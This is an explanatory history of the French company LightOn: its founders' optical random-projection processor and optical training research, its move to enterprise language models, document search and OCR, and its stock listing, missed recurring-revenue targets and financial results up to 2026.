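# LightOn and its founders: from optical computing to enterprise language models in France

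## The founders and their optical processor, 2015 to 2021

LightOn is a Paris company that sells software for using language models on an organisation's own documents. Igor Carron, Laurent Daudet, Sylvain Gigan and Florent Krzakala founded it in 2016. In August 2025, the company announced that Daudet was leaving day-to-day management for academic work (LightOn, 2025), and on 9 July 2026 it announced that Carron had resigned as chairman, chief executive and director (LightOn, 2026). Jean-Philippe Baert is now chief executive and Marie de Lauzon chairs the board. The company's first product, which it no longer sells, was a processor that computed with scattered laser light.

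### The four founders

Carron is an engineer with a doctorate from Texas A&M University, where he was assistant director of the Spacecraft Technology Center. He managed technical teams on space and nuclear projects, and he wrote Nuit Blanche, a blog on algorithms and sensors with more than 7 million views, according to LightOn's *Our Team*. He also co-organised the Paris Machine Learning meetups. Daudet is a physics professor at Université Paris Cité who works on signal processing. Gigan, a professor at Sorbonne University, studies how light travels through materials that scatter it. Krzakala trained as a particle physicist, moved to statistical physics, and now runs a laboratory at EPFL in Lausanne that applies it to machine learning.

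In a seminar talk, *Promises and challenges of massive-scale AI*, Daudet (2021) traced the company back to Carron's blog. One of the blog's subjects was compressive sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has values. This is possible when most of the values are zero, and measurements that mix the signal at random work very well. Gigan knew that mist, snow and human tissue mix light at random as it passes through them. Krzakala knew that random mixing was also useful in machine learning.

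### Why anyone would want a machine that multiplies matrices

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers (a vector) by a table of adjustable numbers called weights (a matrix), then applies a simple non-linear function to the result. A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to compute a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, given the words so far, which lets it produce text. Training means running text through the network, measuring the error of the prediction, working out how each weight contributed to that error, and adjusting the weights slightly. Nearly all the arithmetic, both in running the network and in working out each weight's contribution, is matrix multiplication.

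Multiplying a vector by a square matrix with N rows takes about N² multiplications, so doubling a layer's width quadruples the number of multiplications. Daudet told his 2021 audience that training GPT-3, the model OpenAI released in 2020, had taken about 3 million hours of graphics-chip (GPU) time and cost $5–10 million.

LightOn's optical processing unit, or OPU, performs a special case of this operation called random projection, which multiplies a data vector by a matrix of random numbers. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random projection roughly preserves the distances between data points, so two similar photographs remain similar. This makes it useful for shrinking data with little computation. With an added non-linear step, it can also expand data so that classes no straight line could separate become separable.

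### How the OPU works

The data go in through a micro-mirror device, the kind of chip found in video projectors, which has about a million tiny mirrors. Each mirror tilts one of two ways, either sending its share of a laser beam onwards to represent a 1 or deflecting it out of the beam to represent a 0. The beam then carries the data as a pattern of light and dark.

The light then enters the scattering material, which in the founders' first experiment was a layer of white paint pigment a few tens of microns thick on a microscope slide. The light bounces from particle to particle and comes out within picoseconds, with every point on the far side receiving some light from every mirror. The positions of the particles determine how strong each contribution is and how far its wave has shifted. The waves reinforce or cancel one another, and a camera on the far side records the resulting speckle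 of bright and dark grains.

Scattering looks chaotic, but it is linear and repeatable. If x is the input vector, the light field arriving at the camera is Mx, where M is a fixed matrix of complex numbers (each one a strength and a phase) that follow a Gaussian, or bell-curve, distribution. A camera registers brightness and not phase, so the output is

y = |Mx|²

with the square taken entry by entry. As long as the paint stays put, so does M. Nobody chooses its entries, and for many purposes nobody needs to know them.

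No one has to store them either, which is the main attraction. With 1 million inputs and 2 million outputs, M has 2 trillion entries. Each entry takes 8 bytes, four for the real part and four for the imaginary, so a conventional computer would need about 16 terabytes to hold M. In *Hardware Beyond Backpropagation* (2020), Julien Launay and colleagues at LightOn reported that their device did a projection of this size in 7 milliseconds. A server processor would need more than a second, by their estimate, and a GPU could not do it at all.

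What are the camera's readings good for? Ohana, Wacker and colleagues (2019), in *Kernel Computations from Large-Scale Random Features Obtained by Optical Processing Units*, gave an exact answer. Send two data vectors x and y through the device (y is now a second input, not the output), multiply their readings pixel by pixel, and take the average. As the number of pixels grows, the average settles on

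k(x,y) = ‖x‖²‖y‖² + |x·y|²

A function like this, which scores how similar two data points are, is called a kernel. To prove the result, we can rotate the axes until x lies along the first and y lies at an angle θ to it, because a complex Gaussian matrix has no preferred direction. The score then depends on only two independent random numbers, u₁ and u₂. The average of |u₁|⁴ is 2 and the average of |u₁|²|u₂|² is 1, which gives ‖x‖²‖y‖²(2cos²θ + sin²θ), or ‖x‖²‖y‖²(1 + cos²θ). For vectors of given lengths, the score is twice as high when they are parallel as when they are perpendicular.

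Kernels make simple classifiers much more accurate, but the textbook method compares every training example with every other, which produces a table of 3.6 billion scores for 60,000 examples. Random projection avoids this table by projecting each example once and then fitting an ordinary linear classifier to the results.

### The 2015 experiment

All four founders signed the paper that first tried this with light. Saade, Caltagirone and colleagues (2015), in *Random Projections through multiple optical scattering*, used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They reduced each image to 17 levels of grey and represented each pixel by a 4×4 block of mirrors, lighting more mirrors for a brighter pixel. The laser carried the pattern through the paint. They averaged the camera image down to 10,000 values and fitted a linear classifier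 to those. (They worked with the square root of the brightness, which leads to a more complicated kernel than the one above.)

A linear classifier on the raw images got 12% of the test digits wrong, while the exact kernel got 1.31% wrong. With 10,000 random projections simulated on a computer, the error was about 2%. The optical results closely matched the simulated ones up to about 2,000 projections, then diverged. Saade and colleagues ruled out noise as the cause because adding even heavy noise to the simulation changed little. They suspected that neighbouring camera pixels were not fully independent, and expected better engineering to fix this.

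MNIST was an easy test even in 2015, and the paper acknowledged that deep networks did better on it. But the experiment showed that a layer of paint can replace a computed random matrix, at least up to a couple of thousand outputs.

Four years later, Ohana and colleagues went much further, using a LightOn prototype. With 100,000 projections on a set of clothing images, the real device was about 1.5 percentage points less accurate than a simulated one, partly because the camera's readings were coarse. They also tested 10,000 projections on image features extracted by existing neural networks. The optical step cut the error from 14.7% to 12.3% when there were only 512 features, but raised it from 13.3% to 16.4% when there were 25,088 and the projection discarded information. The OPU used 45 joules per batch whatever the size of the projection. An NVIDIA P100, a GPU of the time, used less energy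 below about 18,000 dimensions, more above that, and over ten times as much at 58,000, where its memory ran out.

### The 1,500 TeraOPS figure

LightOn put the processor on the market in March 2021 as the LightOn Appliance, a box for a standard server rack. In *LightOn Optical Processing Unit* (2021), Charles Brossollet and colleagues reported a performance of 1,500 trillion operations a second (1,500 TeraOPS). Daudet repeated the figure in his slides from the same year and listed a power draw of 30 watts and a speed of about a thousand projections a second.

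Whether that figure is right depends on the size of the projection. Multiplying a vector of m entries by a matrix with n rows takes n×m multiplications and n×(m−1) additions. The device has 1,039,680 mirrors and 2,228,224 camera pixels, so one full-size pass is equivalent to about 4.6 trillion operations. At a thousand passes a second, that would be about 4,600 TeraOPS, roughly three times the stated figure.

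*Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (Wang, Müller and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that all four founders co-wrote, gives the calculation behind the figure of 1,500 TeraOPS. At full resolution the camera captures only 340 frames a second, and 340 passes of 4.6 trillion operations each come to a little over 1,500 trillion operations a second. The paper misprints the operations per pass as 4.6 billion, but its total is right. The camera runs faster when it reads fewer of its rows. If its speed rises in proportion, it can capture a thousand projections a second with about 760,000 outputs, and the total is again near 1,500 TeraOPS. The figure therefore assumes a million inputs, and either two million outputs at 340 projections a second or fewer outputs at a higher speed.

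The figure still should not be compared directly with a GPU's. A GPU can multiply by any matrix its user supplies, including the trained weights of a neural network, while the OPU multiplies only by the random matrix fixed by its paint. It therefore cannot run a trained network, and most of its trillions of operations are useful only to someone who needs a random matrix of that size. The OPU is also less precise, with single-bit inputs and 8-bit outputs, which is coarser than much of the arithmetic GPUs do. Wang and colleagues listed both limitations themselves, and added that each projection in their work took four passes through the device, which cuts the effective speed to a quarter.

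LightOn was less careful in its marketing. In his 2021 talk, Daudet presented the appliance as 200 times better than NVIDIA's latest boards in operations per watt, although his previous slide noted that the OPU's operations were "not directly comparable to Flops", the usual unit for a chip's arithmetic. In a later talk, *Photonic computing for large-scale AI applications*, Daudet (2025) gave a headline figure of 2,200 TeraOPS, still at 30 watts.

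### Training neural networks with light

The obvious goal was to train large networks, and for that LightOn needed a training method built around a random matrix. Arild Nøkland had published one, direct feedback alignment, in 2016.

The standard method, backpropagation, starts from the error at the network's output and works backwards. The correction signal for layer i is

δᵢ = (Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ δᵢ₊₁) ⊙ f′(aᵢ)

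Here Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ is the next layer's weight matrix, transposed, δᵢ₊₁ is the next layer's own correction signal, f′(aᵢ) measures how sensitive layer i is to a change in its input, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Each layer has to wait for the one after it. Direct feedback alignment replaces the first part with a random projection of the output error e:

δᵢ = (Bᵢ e) ⊙ f′(aᵢ)

where Bᵢ is a random matrix that never changes. Every layer gets its signal straight from the output, so all of them can update at the same time. It is surprising that this works at all, since the signal a layer receives is at first the wrong one. But over the course of training the forward weights drift into an arrangement in which the random feedback points in a useful direction. This drift is the "alignment" of the name.

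The method suits the OPU unusually well because B must be fixed but need not be known. This is useful because measuring the matrix of a scattering material takes hours even with fast methods, and can take days, as Gupta, Gribonval and colleagues noted in *Don't take it lightly* (2019). The mirrors accept only zeros and ones, so LightOn's researchers rounded each entry of the error to −1, 0 or 1 and sent the positive and negative parts through separately. Training also needs Be, but the camera records |Be|², so in 2020 they recovered the missing phase by letting the light interfere with a reference beam. Gupta and colleagues had shown how to do this without a reference beam, by projecting the differences between the data and known reference inputs and working out the phases from the resulting distances.

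*Light-in-the-loop* (Launay, Poli and colleagues, 2020) reported the first network trained this way. It had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and classified MNIST digits with 95.8% accuracy, against 97.6% for the same algorithm on a GPU. Only the feedback step was optical. An ordinary chip ran the network forwards, and the OPU was not used after training. Later that year, *Hardware Beyond Backpropagation* improved on the MNIST result and added Cora, which involves sorting scientific papers by topic using the citations between them.

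| Test accuracy (%) | Backpropagation | Direct feedback alignment, rounded error, on a GPU | The same, on the OPU | Only the last layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98.4 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Cora papers | 82.3 | 81.5 | 80.6 | 48.2 |

The last column shows the results to expect if the random feedback had taught the inner layers nothing. The optical results were far better, especially on Cora. But Launay and colleagues reported that the OPU gave no speed-up on networks this small, and that direct feedback alignment cannot train convolutional networks, then the standard design for images.

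In the large test, reported in the 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues trained a Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with 1.07 billion weights, of which 330 million received the optical signal directly. It learned to write film dialogue in roughly the right format, with speakers' names in capitals and recognisable phrases, but the lines had little logical connection. Training took about 20 hours, compared with about 2 using backpropagation on the same set-up. To keep the training time down to 20 hours, they had to limit the model's context to 24 tokens (word pieces), when about 1,000 was usual, because the number of projections grows with the amount of text.

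The OPU was slow here because the model's projections were small. They had about a thousand inputs and two thousand outputs, a tiny fraction of what the device can handle, and the mirrors and camera take about as long over a small projection as over a fairly large one. By the paper's measurement, the OPU performed 6 billion operations a second during this training run, which is about one 250,000th of 1,500 TeraOPS.

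Results were better on high-dimensional data. On a climate-prediction task with 55,296 inputs and 13,824 outputs, the optically trained network made errors about as large as those of a network trained by backpropagation. In a timing test on very large, plain networks, the optical method was faster. With 96 layers of 3,080 units each, it took 13.09 milliseconds per example, against 13.39 for backpropagation, and it stayed ahead as the networks grew to 2.7 billion weights. But the margin was small, the data were synthetic, and nobody uses this type of network for language. The case for optical training at the largest scales is still an extrapolation from this test. In his 2025 talk, Daudet said that the language model does train, but with "modest performances" and ten times more slowly than on a GPU.

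### From patent to supercomputer

The inventors' patent application dated from 4 February 2015, before the company existed, according to *Entrée en incubation du projet de startup LightOn* (2015), a press release from PSL, the Paris university group whose laboratories had hosted much of the research. The application's five owners were PSL's foundation, the technology-transfer arm of the engineering school ESPCI, Université Paris Diderot, the national research agency CNRS, and Carron, an independent consultant and the only individual among them. The start-up incubator Agoranov took the project in that November.

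The first OPU began working in a data centre on 21 December 2017. In 2018 LightOn raised €2.9 million in seed funding from investors including Quantonation and Anorak, according to Converge Digest's *LightOn raises EUR 2.9 million for optics-based data processing for AI*. It licensed the core technology from PSL. Outside researchers could try a prototype called Zeus through the French cloud provider OVH. The Next Platform, a trade publication on high-end computing, reported that the company had 13 people and was still looking for proof that the device was worth having, and that a GPU did about as well on smaller problems. LightOn later ran its own cloud service and offered academics 20 free hours on it.

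Carron announced in Nuit Blanche's *Computing with Light* (2021) that the appliance rented from €1,900 a month. He added that the company had just retired one of its cloud units after more than 800 days of full-time work, which is decent evidence that the hardware was durable.

In December 2021 Carron announced in Nuit Blanche's *LightOn Photonic coprocessor integrated into European AI Supercomputer* (2021) that an OPU had been installed in one of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. The machine was Jean Zay, which the CNRS computing centre IDRIS operates, and the partner in the pilot was GENCI, the French agency that buys computing time for public research. TechRadar's *This powerful supercomputer can now run on light instead of electric current* reported that selected users would have access for a few months, for work on areas including satellite images, data privacy and language processing.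 Daudet later said that LightOn wanted to know whether an OPU could speed up the training of a model like GPT-3.

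## From optical hardware to language models and document search, 2020 to 2026

### Why the founders moved to language models

In slides for a December 2025 talk, Daudet dated the start of LightOn's work on language models to May 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3. While exploring what the OPU could do for such models, the founders learned to train them on GPUs, and, Daudet wrote, "we realized there was an immediate market for it". In 2021 LightOn separated its software from its hardware, built a business on the software and kept the hardware as internal research.

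Daudet also argued publicly for very large models. In LightOn's slides for his November 2021 talk, he cited the 2020 scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, who had reported that a language model's errors fall steadily as its size and training computation grow. For a maker of processors, this was a reason to develop new hardware and an equally good reason to sell the models.

LightOn published its first French language model, PAGnol, in October 2021, two months before Carron announced the OPU pilot on the Jean Zay supercomputer. Five of PAGnol's eight authors had also co-written the paper *LightOn Optical Processing Unit* that July.

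Besides Daudet's commercial reason, there is a technical reason why LightOn did not carry the OPU into its new business. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text: two to run the network forwards, two to carry the error back through the layers, and two to calculate the weight's correction. Direct feedback alignment, the method LightOn used for optical training, uses light only to carry the error back. Even an infinitely fast OPU would therefore remove at most a third of the arithmetic, though updating all the layers at once brings a further gain. The OPU cannot do the forward pass, because its matrix is fixed and the model's matrices change at every training step. It therefore could not help serve customers who pay for answers from a finished model, since producing those answers requires only forward passes.

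LightOn stopped selling the device some time after November 2021, but the exact date is unclear. Customers could still have one on their own premises or use one through the cloud that month, according to Université Paris Cité's notice of Daudet's talk. LuxProvide's *LIGHTON*, an undated profile by Luxembourg's supercomputer operator, describes the OPU in the past tense. Neither Daudet's slides nor LightOn's web page on its hardware gives a date or a reason for the withdrawal. In 2025 Daudet described the technology as "back to the lab" and still thought optical training might be faster for much larger models.

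### PAGnol, Noor and Falcon

Launay, Tommasone and colleagues (2021), in *PAGnol*, described a family of French models similar in kind to GPT-3. The largest, PAGnol-XL, had 1.5 billion weights, more than any earlier model for French. They trained the family on Jean Zay and used the same amount of computation for PAGnol-XL as had been used for CamemBERT, an earlier French model 13 times smaller. Since the computation needed for training grows with the number of weights times the number of tokens, PAGnol-XL can have processed only about a thirteenth as much text. Launay and colleagues relied on scaling laws in choosing to train a larger model on less text, and fitted one for French. PAGnol set a new best result on a summarisation task. Launay and colleagues published the weights of the models up to the size they called Large, but not those of PAGnol-XL.

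LightOn then worked with the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi. In 2022 they released Noor, a model for Modern Standard Arabic. Daudet called it the world's first large language model in Arabic, a claim that depends on how large a model has to be to count. That November the newspaper Al-Ittihad ran an article written with Noor.

TII's next models, the Falcon series, were much better known. They had open weights: TII published the trained parameters so that anyone could run the models on their own machines. The largest model had 180 billion parameters. LightOn's staff helped build the training data. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) lists nine authors, five of them as LightOn employees: Guilherme Penedo, Daniel Hesslow, Alessandro Cappelli, Baptiste Pannier and Julien Launay.

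Most developers at the time mixed web pages with curated sources such as books and technical papers because they believed web text alone was too poor. To test this, the RefinedWeb team trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights on 27 billion and 60 billion tokens, using a different dataset each time, and compared how well they did tasks without being shown examples. Filtering out bad pages and removing duplicates each helped considerably. Models trained only on the cleaned web text matched the GPT-3 series.

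Despite this result, TII still used some curated text to train Falcon. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that 84% of Falcon's 3,500 billion training tokens came from the web and 16%, or about 560 billion, came from curated sources.

LightOn soon lost several of these researchers. Launay, Pannier and Hesslow founded another start-up, Adaptive ML, in 2023, and Penedo went to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, where he kept working on web datasets. LightOn kept releasing its own models. Daudet's list includes Mambaoutai, Lyra, Alfred and Rita, which generates protein sequences. The first Alfred was a tuned version of Falcon, and a later one, Alfred-sv5, is the model LightOn offers for computers with no outside connection.

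### How Paradigm answers a question

LightOn's document software is a platform called Paradigm. When the company listed on the stock exchange, it described Paradigm as a combination of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and agents (LightOn, 2024). In RAG, software finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model, which answers from them.

Suppose an employee of a hospital group asks how much notice the hospital must give to end its cleaning contract. Without access to the contract, a language model's answer would only be a guess. The following steps describe RAG systems in general, with LightOn's own parts named where the company has described them.

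Before anyone asks a question, software reads every document and turns scanned pages into text. It then splits the text into passages, often of a few hundred words each, because a whole document, such as a contract, covers too many subjects to match any one question well. A neural network called an encoder converts each passage into one or more vectors, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. An index stores the vectors with a pointer to the original page and a record of who may open it.

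When the question arrives, the system must identify the user. Daudet's slides list single sign-on, access by role and audit logs among Paradigm's parts. The safest design removes passages the user isn't allowed to see before the language model reads anything, because the model can repeat whatever it has read. The encoder also converts the question into vectors, and the search engine picks the closest passages, perhaps ten. The language model receives the question and those passages and writes an answer, such as "three months by registered letter". The employee can then check it against the clause it came from.

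If the search returns an expired contract, the answer will be wrong even though it cites a real document, and a better language model will not help much. When LightOn announced an update to Paradigm, it argued for giving the model better inputs rather than making it work harder. Most of the company's recent research has been about finding and reading documents.

Some requests, such as comparing a dozen suppliers' bids, take more than one search. For these, an agent (a language model that chooses its next step and calls other software) can read scans or run Python code. In March 2026 LightOn added live web search from Linkup, another Paris start-up (LightOn, 2026).

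Customers can run Paradigm on their own computers, but language models need GPUs. In November 2025 LightOn approved a compact NVIDIA configuration for smaller firms (LightOn, 2025), but three weeks later it said that customers' projects were running late for lack of hardware (LightOn, 2025). It began to offer hosting on GPUs that a partner, Oreus, operates at Eybens in the French Alps.

LightOn released its newest platform, LightOn Suite, in October 2026. It runs on the French cloud provider Scaleway, either as a shared service or in an isolated environment for a single customer, and customers can also run it in their own cloud. According to ABC Bourse's *LightOn lance LightOn Suite et rend LightOnOCR-3 disponible en API managée* (2026), LightOn makes the models that read and search the documents, while the model that writes the answer can be an open model hosted by Scaleway or one from a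 supplier such as Mistral, Anthropic or OpenAI.

### ModernBERT and late-interaction search

An encoder processes a whole text at once and produces a vector for every token, based on the words on both sides, rather than generating text as a model like GPT-3 does. Google's BERT, from 2018, was the best-known encoder. Many search systems still used it or its descendants years later, although it could process only 512 tokens at a time.

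In December 2024 LightOn and Answer.AI, an American research laboratory, released ModernBERT as a replacement for BERT. According to *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), ModernBERT was trained on 2 trillion tokens and accepts 8,192 at a time, 16 times BERT's limit. Its smaller version was the first encoder of its size to beat Microsoft's DeBERTaV3, released in 2021, on the GLUE language-understanding tests. It also processed short texts twice as fast as DeBERTaV3, and long ones twice as fast as the next fastest encoder.

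Much of ModernBERT's speed on long texts comes from how it handles attention, the step in which the network compares tokens with one another. Comparing each of the 8,192 tokens with all the others takes about 67 million comparisons. In most layers, ModernBERT compares each token only with those in a 128-token window around it, which takes about 1 million. Every third layer still compares all the tokens, so that information can travel across the whole text.

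Search systems can use an encoder's output in two ways. The usual one is to compress each passage into a single vector and compare it with a single vector for the question. Late interaction keeps one vector per token. For each token of the question, the system finds the most similar token in the passage, and then adds up these best matches:

score(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the vector of the question's i-th token, dⱼ is the vector of the passage's j-th token, and the dot product measures their similarity. The interaction is "late" because the encoder processes the question and the passage separately before their vectors are compared, so the passages' vectors can be computed in advance.

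In this example, a search for "cleaning notice" is compared with two passages, the first from the contract and the second from a memo about the staff kitchen. The passages are shortened to three words each, and the similarities are invented.

| | Contract: "cleaners" | "terminate" | "months" | Memo: "cleaning" | "kitchen" | "mop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cleaning | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
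| notice | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The contract's best matches are 0.9 and 0.7, for a score of 1.6. The memo's are 1.0 and 0.2, for a score of 1.2, so the contract correctly ranks first. If the system instead averaged the word vectors into one vector per text, the memo would rank first. The dot product of two averages equals the average of all the pairwise dot products, which is 2.3/6, or 0.38, for the contract and 2.5/6, or 0.42, for the memo. The memo's three words about cleaning raise its average enough to outweigh the fact that it contains nothing about notice. Real single-vector encoders learn a more sophisticated representation than a plain average, but they still have to fit everything in a passage into one list of numbers.

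The drawback of storing a vector for each token is the space it takes. A 300-token passage with 128 numbers per token takes 38,400 numbers before compression, 50 times the 768 in a typical single vector. ModernBERT's developers tested the model with both methods and reported leading results for each. The extra storage is probably worth paying for at a company whose customers search contracts and technical files, where one term can decide whether a passage is relevant.

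### Reading the page: LightOnOCR

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns images of pages into text that a search engine can search. Older systems find the blocks on the page, recognise the characters, and then work out the reading order, so a mistake at one stage carries into the next. LightOnOCR is a single network that takes in the image and outputs the text. LightOn released the first version in October 2025 and reported that it ran 1.73 times faster than one rival, DeepSeekOCR, and 6.49 times faster than another, dots.ocr.

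The second version followed in January 2026. *LightOnOCR* (Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin, 2026) described a model with 1 billion weights that was trained on transcriptions produced by other models, a method called distillation. The training examples included many scans, French documents and scientific papers. The model achieved the best result to date on OlmOCR-Bench, a standard test of 1,403 pages, though it was one-ninth the size of the previous best models. LightOn based this ranking on a comparison that left out the test's headers and footers category and took most of the rivals' scores from their own publications.

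Taghadouini and colleagues also trained the model to mark where the pictures are on a page. They based its reward on the area where its box overlaps the correct one, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If its box is the right size but half a width too far to the right, the overlap is half a box and the total area is one and a half boxes, so the score is one third.

The model's small size matters commercially because, as LightOn pointed out, customers can run it on their own machines. It also means that retraining takes little compute. In June 2026, LightOn added Arabic by training the model further on 12,000 artificial pages with known transcriptions (LightOn, 2026).

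Outside researchers have found the same strength and a weakness. *Cross-Temporal Sinhala OCR* (2026) compared systems on 202 real pages in Sinhala, one of Sri Lanka's languages. After further training on Sinhala, LightOnOCR-2 got 1.05% of characters wrong, against 2.06% for Google Document AI and 10.69% for the older open-source program Tesseract. Google's system did slightly better on one of the five measures. LightOnOCR-2's error rate was 1.66% on pages from the 1980s and 0.58% on modern ones. Google's system had no such training, so the comparison shows what a small adapted model can do but is weak evidence of how the two products compare as sold.

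*OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata* (2026) reported a weakness in LightOnOCR on handwritten-style pottery labels. Without adaptation, the model wrote an average of 509 characters per label, where about 72 would do. It added formatting codes and comments, including one note that the image contained a simple sketch. A rival model, olmOCR2, wrote 77 characters without adaptation. Further training stopped LightOnOCR from adding the extra text and cut its time per label from 2.95 seconds to 1.42.

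LightOnOCR-2 soon lost its lead. In June, Cadot (2026) reported in *Mistral lance OCR 4, une IA capable de déchiffrer les manuscrits* that Mistral, France's best-known AI company, had a new system, OCR 4, for manuscripts and 170 languages. On 8 October LightOn released LightOnOCR-3, in versions with 0.8 billion and 4 billion weights, and said that it ranked first on the average of three open tests, including OlmOCR-Bench. The same month, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) presented another model with 0.8 billion weights in *OvisOCR3 Technical Report*, with leading results on several tests, some public and some their own. The two claims rest on different tests, so it is hard to say which model reads better. LightOn is clearly among the leaders in a field where a lead lasts only months.

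### The refocus on search

LightOn was already moving towards search under Carron. By late 2025 it was selling its platform as "Enterprise Search & Reason". On 2 June 2026 it launched LightOn Console, which lets other software companies build LightOn's document search into their own products. Carron argued in the announcement (LightOn, 2026) that, until then, a company that wanted AI agents to use its internal documents had to either build an expensive search system or hand confidential data to American technology giants.

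Baert, who became chief executive in July, spent the summer reviewing LightOn's products, customers and organisation. On 29 September he announced that the company would concentrate its sales effort on search and simplify its range, as ABC Bourse's *LightOn présente une hausse de son chiffre d’affaires au premier semestre 2026* (2026) reported. He reasoned that specialists in RAG and search already respected LightOn's technology and large organisations already used it, but this had not yet produced lasting commercial growth. He wanted to put the company's resources into the customers and uses with the most potential.

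LightOn Suite, launched two weeks later, follows that plan. One part, Core, reads and indexes an organisation's documents once, so that each new AI project does not make its own copy with its own access rules. The other, Apps, lets staff build tools on that index, for example to compare contract clauses or analyse suppliers' offers. The choice of search also makes sense because little of the rest of the system is LightOn's own. Customers can already buy the model that writes the answers from Mistral, Anthropic or OpenAI, all far larger companies.

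## The stock market listing, the missed targets and the founders' departures, 2024 to 2026

LightOn's shares began trading on 26 November 2024 on Euronext Growth Paris, a market for small and medium-sized companies. LightOn raised €11.9 million by selling 1,150,000 new shares at €10.35 each. Investors had asked for €15.2 million worth of shares. The share price valued the company at about €62 million, according to Euronext (2024), which described LightOn as the first company devoted purely to generative AI to list in Europe.

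### Why LightOn went public

Better-known European AI companies, including Mistral in France and DeepL and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had stayed private and raised venture capital, as the news digest *France LightOn increases first half revenue by 15 percent* noted. Carron and Daudet, then co-chief executives, gave money and standing as their reasons for listing LightOn. When it announced the offer, LightOn (2024) said it planned to use the proceeds first to repay convertible bonds from 2018. About 60% of the remainder would go on sales, marketing and recruitment, and about 40% on Paradigm's technology and computing power for research.

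Judging by its terms, the public sale suited so small a company, though a venture fund could also have paid for all this. French taxpayers who bought the new shares could, within limits, take 18% of the cost off their income tax, and could hold the shares in tax-favoured savings plans, so LightOn could appeal to private savers as well as funds. The investment firm Axon Partners Group had already committed €3 million, nearly a third of the basic offer. Mistral, which trains very large models, needs sums that a market for small companies could hardly supply.

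LightOn expected costs to take roughly a sixth of its basic offer of €10.4 million, leaving about €8.7 million.

The listing also came in a weak year for sales. In 2023 LightOn had made a profit on revenue of €8 million, thanks to Forge, a service that helped customers build their own language models. In 2024 it switched to selling yearly or multi-year licences for Paradigm, and first-half revenue fell to about €0.6 million, with a net loss of about €2.1 million. LightOn disclosed these figures in the offer and presented the drop as temporary. It forecast revenue of about €40 million in 2027, with EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) at 40% of revenue. Investors had to believe a good part of that forecast to justify the €62 million price.

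### The targets for recurring revenue

LightOn asked investors to track its progress through annual recurring revenue, or ARR. LightOn (2026) defines this as "Revenue projected on an annual basis for contracts existing at period-end". A three-year licence for €300,000 that starts on 1 December adds €100,000 to ARR at the end of that month, but only about €8,000 to the year's revenue. ARR therefore gives an early indication of future revenue.

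| Date | Target for ARR | ARR reached |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | – | €0.9 million |
| December 2024 | €1.8 million | €1.2 million |
| December 2025 | €6 million, cut to €3–4 million in September 2025 and to about €2 million in December | €1.9 million |
| June 2026 | – | €1.9 million |
| December 2027 | about €35 million | – |

LightOn missed the first target within six weeks of listing. LightOn's *FY 2024 Revenue* (2025) attributes this mainly to "signature delays", but those explain only part of the gap. LightOn had expected about 10 customers by December, averaging €180,000 of ARR each, and it had 8. Eight customers of that size would have brought in €1.44 million, so the contracts were also smaller than planned.

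In the same announcement, on 3 February 2025, LightOn confirmed the €6 million target for the end of that year, which required ARR to grow fivefold in eleven months. By the end of June, ARR had reached €1.23 million. LightOn's *Revenue for the six-month period ended 30 June 2025* (2025), published on 9 September, lowered the target to €3–4 million. The company explained that a Paradigm sale usually takes several months because customers hold tenders or run pilot projects first.

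Even the lower target was ambitious. Five contracts signed in July and August had added an average of about €56,000 each to ARR, bringing it to €1.51 million. At that average, LightOn needed some 27 more contracts in four months to reach €3 million.

On 15 December LightOn gave up that target as well. In *Adjustment of ARR target for FY 2025* (2025), it forecast about €2 million and blamed the worldwide shortage of GPUs. It also withdrew its promise of positive EBITDA and free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) for 2026, and expected to become profitable only at the end of that year.

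The shortage plausibly explains some of the delay, but in September LightOn had already conceded €2–3 million of the eventual €4.1 million shortfall and blamed long sales cycles. In December, it did not say how many contracts were waiting for hardware.

ARR then stayed flat for six months. In July 2026 the company again cited GPUs, along with customers' budget decisions and tension in the Middle East, according to *LightOn accélère son activité, mais revoit ses perspectives de trésorerie*, a Zonebourse report published by BFM Bourse. LightOn earned most of its revenue in France, so trouble in the Middle East could reduce new sales there but would put little of its existing revenue at risk.

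More worryingly, the half-year results showed that LightOn's new contracts had only made up for expired ones that customers had not renewed, ABC Bourse reported. The company's earlier explanations had all concerned customers who were slow to arrive. A chip shortage is a much weaker explanation for customers leaving, especially if they already had a working system. Some of them may only have been testing Paradigm, since LightOn had said its early customers were in a trial phase.

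### Revenue, losses and staff

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €1.13 million | €1.74 million | €1.07 million |
| Net loss | €4.81 million | €7.39 million | €3.96 million |
| Average number of staff | 34 | 52 | 58 |

LightOn's revenue grew by 54% in 2025 as its business shifted from services to licences. Paradigm licences brought in €1.5 million, up from €538,000, while revenue from Forge services fell from €455,000 to €127,000, according to Quartr's *LightOn (ALTAI) Q4 2025 TU earnings summary*.

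LightOn's revenue in the first half of 2026 was €1.07 million, 51% more than a year earlier, but most of that increase had already happened by the end of 2025. Revenue was €0.71 million in the first half of 2025, leaving €1.03 million for the second, so growth over the following six months was only 4%. With ARR flat, there was little reason to expect a faster rise in the months after that.

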